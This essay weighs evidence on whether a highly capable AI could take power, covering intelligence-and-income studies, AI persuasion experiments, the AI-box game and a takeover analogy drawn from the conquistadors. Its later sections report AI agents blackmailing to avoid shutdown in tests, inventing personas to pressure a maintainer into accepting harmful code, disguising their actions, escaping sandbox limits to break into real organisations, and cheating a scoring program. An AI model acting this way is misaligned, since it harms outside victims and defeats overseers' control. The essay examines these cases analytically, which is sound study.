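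The argument from unforeseeable strategies is also very hard to test. Thinking of a way for an AI to take control seems to support it, but if nobody can think of one, its defenders can say they would expect that. We also can't use it to estimate how likely such a strategy is. And if we allow for unforeseen strategies, we should allow for unforeseen obstacles too, which is more or less what Elkus means by friction. The comparison isn't quite even, because a planner searches for strategies while most obstacles exist without anyone searching for them, but human opponents will be searching as well.

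Researchers could test the weaker claim that AI systems find methods their designers didn't think of. In one of Schneier's examples, an AI playing simulated football was supposed to shoot past the goalkeeper, but it learned to kick the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to leave the goal to throw it in. In another, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not setting off its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because there were no sensors on the back.

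These systems were far from superintelligent, so surprising people evidently doesn't take much intelligence. However, the designers weren't trying to stop the systems, and could see what had happened and change the reward. In a more relevant test, experts would list every way they could think of to get into a closed test system, then defend it. Researchers could count how often AI systems of different abilities got in by an unlisted route, and give the defenders a bigger head start each time. If more capable systems kept overcoming bigger head starts, the argument would become more convincing. If their success levelled off, that would be some evidence for Davis's point about the elephant, although a supporter of the argument could still say that a superintelligence would be different.

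## Whether more intelligent people and groups hold more power

Sceptics point out that physicists don't run the world. Their opponents answer that humans run it and chimpanzees don't. Both are correct, since the first compares individual people and the second compares species. It is less clear which comparison is more relevant to AI.

The best data on individuals cover income, wealth, leadership and public office. These data don't measure whether anyone gave something up unwillingly. For example, a surgeon may earn a lot because patients want operations, but she gains no power over healthy people.

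Most of the studies use intelligence tests. Test makers usually set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average. About one in 44 scores above 130, two standard deviations above the average.

### Income and wealth

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that had followed a large group of Americans since 1979. By 2004 they were in or near their forties, and 7,403 of them had taken a military aptitude test that researchers often treat as an IQ test. People with higher scores earned more. The paper's abstract puts the difference at $234 to $616 a year for each IQ point, though Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) gives the lower figure as $202. On the abstract's figures,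 someone with an IQ of 130 would earn about $7,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an IQ of 100.

The correlation between IQ and income was 0.30, according to *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on the study. A correlation of 0 means two things have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that IQ and income have in common, here 0.30², or 9%.

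Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth when he compared people in similar circumstances. If intelligence had helped some of them reach those circumstances, for example by getting them a better job, the comparison would hide part of its effect.

In Sweden, intelligence seems to help people make money from what they own. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets*, matched the military test scores of men born between 1951 and 1975 with their tax records. Test scores predicted income from capital, such as dividends and interest, almost three times as strongly as they predicted earnings from work. When the researchers compared brothers, to allow for family background, the relationship with capital income was still more than twice as strong as the one with earnings. Men with higher scores also earned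 better returns on their savings. This doesn't contradict Zagorsky directly, because income from capital isn't the same as total wealth and the studies cover different countries, but it would be misleading to summarize the evidence as showing that intelligence has nothing to do with wealth.

In a study of 59,000 Swedish men, the highest earners did not have the highest average cognitive test scores, though we might expect them to if intelligence reliably brought power. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. One explanation, quoted by the University of Amsterdam (2023), is that luck and social background probably play a large part.

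Studies of Finland and Norway did not find this plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar Finnish data and found almost the same pattern as in Sweden for the lower 90% of earners, but among the top 10%, average scores kept rising, and rose faster towards the very top. He called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He then repeated the analysis with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and got the same result. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings.

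The studies disagree about the shape of the curve but roughly agree that top earners are clearly above average in intelligence and mostly well short of the highest scores. In Terviö's data, 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest of nine possible scores. The lowest scores were almost absent among top earners in Finland and Norway, so a low score seems to keep people out of the top 1%. A high score isn't enough to get in, since some men with high scores earned very little.

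### Leadership and office

Leadership is closer to power than income is, because a leader gets other people to act. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined the results of 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21, or 0.27 after allowing for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples. A study of managers alone, for example, leaves out most people with low scores, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

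An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.27, a person with that IQ has an expected leadership score 2 × 0.27 = 0.54, or about half a standard deviation, above average. Intelligence and leadership share 0.27², or about 7%, of their variation. The table extends the calculation to other scores, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve.

| IQ | Expected leadership, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being an above-average leader | Chance of being in the top 2.3% of leaders |
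|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 115 | 0.27 | 61% | 4% |
| 130 | 0.54 | 71% | 6% |
| 145 | 0.81 | 80% | 11% |

Sceptics can cite the 7% and the nearly three in ten people with an IQ of 130 who are below-average leaders. The last column supports their opponents, because even with this weak correlation, someone with an IQ of 130 is more than three times as likely as an average person to be an exceptional leader.

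Judge and colleagues also found that leadership was more strongly correlated with perceived intelligence than with scores on written tests. People may follow those who seem clever, and they may also assume that anyone in charge is clever.

Company bosses show a similar pattern. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had been chief executives. All had taken the military's tests at about 18, before they had much chance to lead. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, which is high but not rare. Cognitive ability predicted who would become a chief executive less well than a score from an interview with a psychologist, which covered traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

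Men in the top 4% for cognitive ability made up 17% of the chief executives of large companies, so they were about four times as likely as the average man to get such a job (17 / 4 ≈ 4.3). But almost none of them got one. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the interview score and height, and found over 100 times as many managers who had a better combination than the median large-company chief executive but didn't get such a job during the seven-year study. Men who ran companies that their families had founded had lower scores than other chief executives. Connections or early experience may have made up for this, or their families may simply have wanted a relative in charge.

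*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) examined every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden. An earlier draft, which covered only municipal politicians, found that they were significantly smarter on average than the population, and better leaders. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that politicians were more able than other people from similar families, so family background doesn't fully explain the difference. Swedish voters and parties, at least, seem to give power to people who are smarter than average.

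Most of these figures come from Nordic countries, where people usually gain power by getting a job, founding a firm or winning an election. They provide little evidence about places where a general can seize the government.

### Why the figures stop at human intelligence

The table can't be reliably extended to an AI far more intelligent than any person. An AI 20 standard deviations above average would have an IQ of 400. Extending the table would put its expected leadership at 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 standard deviations above average, a level that only about one person in 30 million reaches. That figure isn't credible, and it doesn't show that even enormous intelligence would produce only a very good politician.

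An IQ score describes where someone stands among other people, so a score of 400 has no clear meaning. The calculation also assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line. Researchers still disagree about whether it flattens out among the top tenth of earners in Sweden and its neighbours, despite having data on hundreds of thousands of people there, and they have no data for an AI far outside that range.

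The correlation also depends on how other traits vary among people. In the Finnish data, cognitive scores correlated at only 0.41 with scores for traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead, so many very intelligent people lack the confidence or the wish to lead. A reader who replied to Patel suggested that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. If so, the human figures would understate its chances of gaining power. But they could also overstate them, because everyone in these studies had a body, legal rights and the ability to hold a job in their own name, and an AI may have none of these.

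### Intelligent nations

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because a person's intelligence also benefits other people. Smarter societies save more and cooperate better, which lets them build things, such as semiconductors, that no individual could.

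The stronger correlation for countries is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because averaging almost cancels out individual luck. Suppose each IQ point adds $400 to a person's income and nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. IQ then accounts for a spread of $6,000 (15 points × $400). If luck and everything else add a spread of about $19,000, the correlation for individuals is 0.30, as in Zagorsky's study. In a country of a million people, the effect of individual luck on average income shrinks to about $19. Average income would be $2,000 higher in a country whose average IQ was 5 points higher, so the correlation between countries would be nearly perfect even though cooperation added nothing.

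The evidence would support Jones only if an extra point of national IQ came with a bigger rise in income than an extra point of individual IQ does. Even then, something else might explain the difference, such as better schools or more honest courts.

The national figures are poor. The best-known collection, which the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002, had test results for fewer than half of the countries it covered and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Critics have objected that many of the test results came from small groups that didn't represent their countries, and that scores from people with little schooling may reflect unfamiliarity with tests.

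Prosperity can also raise test scores, through better schooling, food and health. In Finland, Terviö reports, the average on the army's nine-step scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 for those born about 13 years later. Each step is half a standard deviation, so scores rose by about 6 IQ points. The Finns' genes can't have changed much in that time. Jones argues that higher scores make countries richer, but if wealth also raises scores, some of the link between the two runs the other way.

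It is still plausible that skilled people achieve more together than apart. But a prosperous nation doesn't necessarily have power over anyone else, since a country like Iceland can be rich and have no army.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees survive today largely where people let them. Humans gained this control by clearing the forests, a form of taking, rather than by persuading or threatening the chimpanzees, who had no way to object. People who fear superintelligence often say that humans can do this because they are more intelligent, and that something far more intelligent than humans could do the same to us.

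The writer David Chapman disputes the first step in his book *Better without AI*. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were much more intelligent than chimpanzees but no more powerful. Powerful technologies began to build up only in the last few thousand years. He credits cultural evolution, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the one before, rather than better brains. A sudden rise in inborn intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the Industrial Revolution either.

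Chapman's main point is that if people with the same brains had very little power for most of human history and an enormous amount recently, brains alone can't explain the difference. This is stronger than his claim that early humans had no more power than chimpanzees, which goes too far. Early humans used fire and spears, and had reached Australia tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

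Chimpanzees had as long as humans to build up a culture, but theirs never got much beyond simple tools. Something about human minds, perhaps language or skill at learning from others, let human culture accumulate. So intelligence could have been necessary for human power even if it took hundreds of thousands of years to produce that power.

An AI wouldn't have to wait that long, because it can learn from what people have already written. But people can also learn from an AI. A chimpanzee can't read a chainsaw manual, but if an AI invented a better battery, human engineers could take one apart and copy it. The comparison with chimpanzees would fit well only if the AI kept its discoveries secret or made them faster than people could understand them.

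### Small armies that defeated empires

In 1519 Hernán Cortés left Cuba for Mexico with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a Macmillan world history textbook. Two years later he took the capital of the Aztec Empire. In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this and two similar cases as possible precedents for AI. The other two were Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

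In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo answers people who thought that a group must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. He calls the usual picture of a military takeover simplistic. The three commanders he discusses began with far fewer soldiers than their opponents, but they had some better technology and used quarrels among the people they wanted to rule. Cortés allied with the Aztecs' enemies, especially the Tlaxcalans, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war.

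Historians also attribute the Spanish victory over the Aztecs to causes that Cortés didn't plan. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from an American history textbook, says that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and mattered as much to the victory as military resources and strategy did. Cortés's local allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and could reasonably have thought that they were using him.

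Albuquerque's success is harder to attribute to disease, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been in contact with Europe's germs. But he captured ports, which take far fewer soldiers to hold than an empire takes to govern, and most of the people living inland never came under his rule.

These cases don't show that the Europeans were more intelligent. The Aztecs had advanced mathematics, astronomy and engineering. The invaders differed from them in weapons, horses, resistance to disease and knowledge of other wars. The conquests do support the claim that a small group can become powerful by joining a conflict between larger ones. An AI might do something similar by helping one company ruin another and becoming indispensable to the winner. Once the Aztecs had lost, Spain claimed authority over the allies Cortés had helped.

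Cortés was probably the richest man in the Americas, but Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* describes how his wealth and popularity led the Spanish crown to curtail his power. The king did this from across an ocean, through officials whom the colonists accepted as legitimate. This supports Patel's view that power depends on authority.

Kokotajlo also picked cases in which the small force won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived. To estimate how often a small force succeeds, historians would also have to list the failures and record which expeditions had local allies, better weapons or help from disease. If well-planned expeditions without those advantages usually failed, the conquests would support the sceptics. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about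 AI, though reading more history later didn't change his overall view.

### Which comparison fits an AI with many copies

The data on individuals apply to a single AI system that does one job, such as Ruth's bookkeeping, but they apply much less well if its owner can run millions of copies. In their interview, Patel and Jones discussed cloning John von Neumann a million times, which is closer to what an AI company could do than making one von Neumann president.

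A large number of cooperating copies of an AI would resemble a society more than a person. Jones's argument about cooperation and Chapman's about culture are the most relevant here because both are about societies, although the national IQ data are too weak to test Jones's. The conquests become relevant if the copies are much weaker than humanity as a whole and need human allies. But unlike the people in a society, who differ from each other and already hold land and legal rights, the copies would share the same weaknesses and own nothing at first.

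An experiment could separate these influences. Researchers could give volunteers real money they could keep, and let AI agents try to get it in a simulated economy with firms, contracts and courts. The researchers would vary the agents' capability, the number of copies, and the money and access the agents started with. The volunteers would say beforehand what they were unwilling to give up.

Suppose a single agent could get $100 from unwilling people with a weaker model and $110 with a stronger one. If 100 copies got a total of $1,000 with the weaker model and $5,000 with the stronger one, intelligence would matter mainly through cooperation, as Jones claims it does for nations. If the copies' total also rose by only 10%, extra intelligence would help a group no more than it helps one agent. If giving the agents a company bank account at the start raised the amounts far more than the stronger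 model did, the results would favour Patel.

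## Whether a machine can talk people into giving things up

An AI with no money, official position or body can still talk. If talking were enough to get things from unwilling people, lacking the rest would matter much less. Researchers have run large experiments on whether AI can change people's opinions, and have started to test whether it can get them to donate money. There is much less evidence on whether it can talk people into giving up things they are determined to keep, and most of that evidence comes from games and accidents.

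### Changing an opinion

You can change your mind about the monarchy without giving anything up, so an opinion is probably the easiest thing for a persuader to get. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4, an AI model made by OpenAI. GPT-4 had personal information about some of the people it debated. These people's odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher than those of people who debated a human.

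Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 81.7% higher odds doesn't mean that 81.7% more people moved. If 30% of those who debated a human moved towards their opponent, the odds would be 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Odds 81.7% higher would be 0.78, which is a chance of about 44%. Without personal information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but by so little that it could have been luck.

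*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to persuade and giving it better instructions mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so.

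The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Some of the gain in persuasiveness may therefore have come from deception rather than better arguments.

None of this shows how AI compares with people who are very good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such people with several of the best AI models available between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, such as raising the state pension age, then discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, compared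 with a chat about something neutral, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Even the highest estimate for any of the 275 people was 4 points below the AI's average.

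The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

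These models persuaded people mostly by giving them more factual claims, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. This is different from what people imagine when they expect a superintelligence to find exactly the words that move us. Ruth might well change her mind about the pension age after reading 37 claims about it, but it is harder to see which facts would persuade her to give $500 to a stranger who has no right to it.

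Even on opinions, slightly more than half of the people who started out opposed to a position still didn't support it after talking to the AI. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. They found a much smaller effect from the AI and no detectable effect from the human persuaders. Earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI had stopped at one or two months.

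### Giving away part of a pound

In their last experiment, the same researchers tested whether AI could get people to part with money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could keep it or give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some spent about ten minutes messaging Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a third group had a neutral chat with an AI. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each.

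Compared with the neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper gave increases of 6.4p and 17.2p, slightly less than three times as much.

These averages don't show how many people the AI persuaded to give who would otherwise have refused. On the earlier version's figures, six more people in every 100 gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave anything gave about 13p more. Even if all six extra donors gave the whole pound, they would add only £6 per 100 people, or 6p per person. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 10.8p, so at least 4.8p of it came from larger donations by people who were already willing to give.

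Donating to Save the Children is also quite different from surrendering money to the persuader. The AI got nothing, and many donors presumably came to think the charity deserved the money. They also had little to lose, since they had only just received the £1, which was worth five minutes' work at the study's rate of about £12 an hour. Ruth might give away most of a small windfall and still refuse to give a persuader $500 of her savings.

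About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people from this experiment another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on how much those people donated. That would matter to a charity that wanted regular donors, but not to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't refute this prediction, since few people would say that giving 20p to a children's charity was against their interests. But AI was much better than trained people at getting someone to give up money, so the prediction now looks less likely to be right.

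The experiment may also overstate how persuasive the AI is. Canvassers are used to talking, but here they had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI may not have the same advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. The participants had also agreed to the conversation and were being paid for it, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger can delete it.

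### Holding out for two hours

In a role-play called the AI-box game, one person plays an AI locked inside a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out but sets out to refuse. Yudkowsky, whose book with Soares warns that people would lose to a superintelligence, first played it in 2002. The game is meant to answer people who say they could easily keep a dangerous AI locked up, however persuasive it was.

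*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The players exchange text messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI throughout. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper agrees to it knowingly. The game therefore comes close to testing persuasion alone.

Yudkowsky played the AI in March 2002 and again in July 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. If they had held out, he would have lost $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. *AI-box experiment* quotes his account of the next three games. He won the first and lost the other two.

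He won both low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. Perhaps people hold out better when giving in would cost them more, but five games are too few to tell. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, there would have been a three in ten chance that they included both low-stakes games.

Many readers couldn't believe that anyone would lose as the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible* quotes one who said he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The rules forbid both players to reveal what they said, so nobody else can check why a gatekeeper lost. Yudkowsky may have found an argument that would work on a real guard. Or he may have convinced the gatekeepers that losing the game would make the public take AI more seriously, which would give a real guard no reason to release a dangerous machine.

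Other people have won as the AI. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once in that role and once as the gatekeeper. But people have more reason to write about a surprising win than a dull loss, so published reports can't tell us how often gatekeepers give in. If the reports are honest, though, a few people who intended to refuse gave in to an ordinary person using only text.

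### Pressure on people who said no

A machine can also use words to threaten people. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on tests that gave AI systems a lot of freedom to act and put an obstacle in the way of their goals. Systems from every major developer in the tests showed at least some willingness to do harmful things, including blackmail. Anthropic didn't know of any such case outside testing at the time, and it has since published research on how it reduced the behaviour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a version of the report's text.

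These tests show that AI systems sometimes attempt blackmail. They provide no evidence about whether it works, because no real person had to decide whether to give in.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that some of the systems in Anthropic's tests threatened to reveal extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. He adds that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived. A commenter on his post objects that Anthropic gave the systems all the information they needed to misbehave. In terms of the compliance rule, the tests gave the systems a means of harm that the brilliant stranger at Ruth's door doesn't have.

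Shambaugh is one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes go into matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and he rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It used personal information about him from the internet and presented invented details as fact. The programmer Willison (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account of the incident on 12 February.

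Shambaugh didn't accept the code, and he calls the attack ineffectual. It was also a poor attempt at coercion, because the harm came first and accepting the code wouldn't have prevented it. Schelling's power to hurt works best when held back. Shambaugh thinks the same attack would work today on the right person, such as someone with a real secret, which is plausible but not shown by his own case.

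People also disagree about how much the agent did by itself. Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told it to write the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged" AI agent and warns that such agents are overhyped, citing a social network for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans. Shambaugh later wrote that the agent's operator had come forward.

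A case from July 2026 is better documented. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing seven models on a computer security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, says agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly used program. It invented several people and used them to press the program's maintainer to approve the code.

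The maintainer refused. Like Ruth's three advisers who ran on one model, the invented people weren't independent, because one agent had written all their messages. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. AISI's staff ended the attempt three days after the unauthorised activity began, when they noticed unusual data leaving their systems and shut down the tests.

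AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the models weren't the versions available to the public. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI doesn't know how far the agent believed the people were real. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI says that in several cases it failed only because people were vigilant.

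Both maintainers said no, which is some evidence that people can resist this kind of pressure. But even if half of all such attempts worked, two in a row would both fail a quarter of the time. People who give in may also keep quiet about it, so failed attempts could be more likely to become public. Maintainers are also unusually hard targets, because checking strangers' code for faults is part of their job. Someone who had never had to review a suspicious request might do worse.

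### When people talk the machine into it

In 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Most of the customers were Anthropic staff, and many tried to get things out of the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how they talked the agent into giving them numerous discount codes and got some items free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

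The agent's shop lost money. When one employee questioned the point of a staff discount if 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools and another AI agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), and weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. The manager refused more than 100 requests to go easy on customers, but it approved about eight times as many and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses.

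Making the agent follow a procedure helped more. Before quoting a price for a new product, it had to look up the cost and the delivery time. Ruth's phone call to the repair firm protects her from the false invoice in the same way.

Staff could still fool the agent in the second phase. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the agent ended up announcing that a human employee had become the chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the shop in their newsroom also found ways to get things for free.

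The experiment is close to the comedy Elkus wanted, in which hucksters swindle the machine. It shows that an agent can be good with words but bad at keeping what it has. An AI that can be talked out of its stock may also have trouble keeping money it gets from people. However, Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, and better instructions reduced them. The same agent firmly refused to explain how to make harmful substances. The models date from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about newer ones.

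### Anyone at all, or some people some of the time

AI can talk some people into giving up some things some of the time, as the donations show. That may be enough for a planner with thousands of possible targets. The stronger claim, that a sufficiently skilled AI could talk anyone into giving up anything, matters when the planner needs one particular person to agree, such as the officer who has to approve a large payment.

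Current AI doesn't come close to the strong version, since about half of the people who disagreed with it didn't change sides even when they had nothing to lose by switching. But most of the experiments measured the effect of one short conversation, and a determined persuader could try again every day.

Suppose 5% of people hand over their money after one conversation. Everyone might have the same 5% chance of giving in each time, or 70% of people might never give in while the other 30% have a one-in-six chance each time, which also makes 5% in the first conversation. The table shows the share of people who would have given in after each number of conversations.

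| Conversations | If everyone can be persuaded | If 70% never give in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |
| 60 | 95% | 30% |

An experiment with one conversation can't distinguish between these possibilities, and even one with five conversations would need a large sample to do so. After 20 conversations, the difference would be obvious.

Researchers could give each volunteer $200 to keep, and include only those who said beforehand that they wouldn't give any of it to the persuader. Each volunteer would then talk once a day for 60 days with an AI or an expert human. Any money they handed over would go to the persuader's side, not to a charity. The rules would ban threats and false statements. The researchers would also publish the transcripts, to avoid the main weakness of the AI-box games.

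The most informative comparison would be between weaker and stronger models. If the share of people who gave in levelled off at 30% with a weak model and 32% with a much stronger one, that would count heavily against the strong claim. If the share rose from 30% to 60% and then to 90% as the models improved, the claim would be much more believable, although no experiment with existing models could prove it for a superintelligence.

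Half of the volunteers should have to read every message, like the gatekeeper in the AI-box game, and the other half should be free to end the conversation at any time. If nearly everyone in the first group eventually paid and hardly anyone in the second did, people's protection would come from being able to stop listening. An officer who must read and answer every payment request has less of that protection than Ruth does at her front door.

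## Whether laws, markets and firms stop a capable system

An agent that nobody listens to can still try to take things without anyone's agreement. Between April and July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of at least five outside organisations without permission. But the agents were running in the companies' own tests, on equipment the companies or their partners provided.

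### Break-ins by AI agents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. On 11 July, some of them began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login details for its messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

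About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had done it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores. This is the kind of friction Elkus describes, because hundreds of capable agents spent days on a plan based on a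 mistake.

The attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that copies of an AI would work together against people. The agents that broke into the company had separate tasks and no instructions to cooperate, yet they divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. However, they were all trying to fool the same scoring program, and the AI systems of rival companies might not have such a shared goal. Some agents also refused to take part, and others got in each other's way. When one suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

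METR's investigation has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

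In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing a more ordinary task, researching medical spending, when it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health agency on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent saw summary statistics and the names of internal files, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

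After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. At one organisation, they obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further in.

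The table compares how the victims found out.

| Victim | How it found out | Time from break-in to finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Before OpenAI told it | 5 days at most |
| Medicare portal | Email from OpenAI | 84 days |
| Organisations in Anthropic's tests | Message from Anthropic | Over three months for the earliest |

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The Australian government hadn't either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When victims can't see a break-in, the chance *d* that an attempt exposes the planner may be very small. But we can't estimate *d* from these cases, because we don't know how many attempts failed or how many break-ins remain undiscovered.

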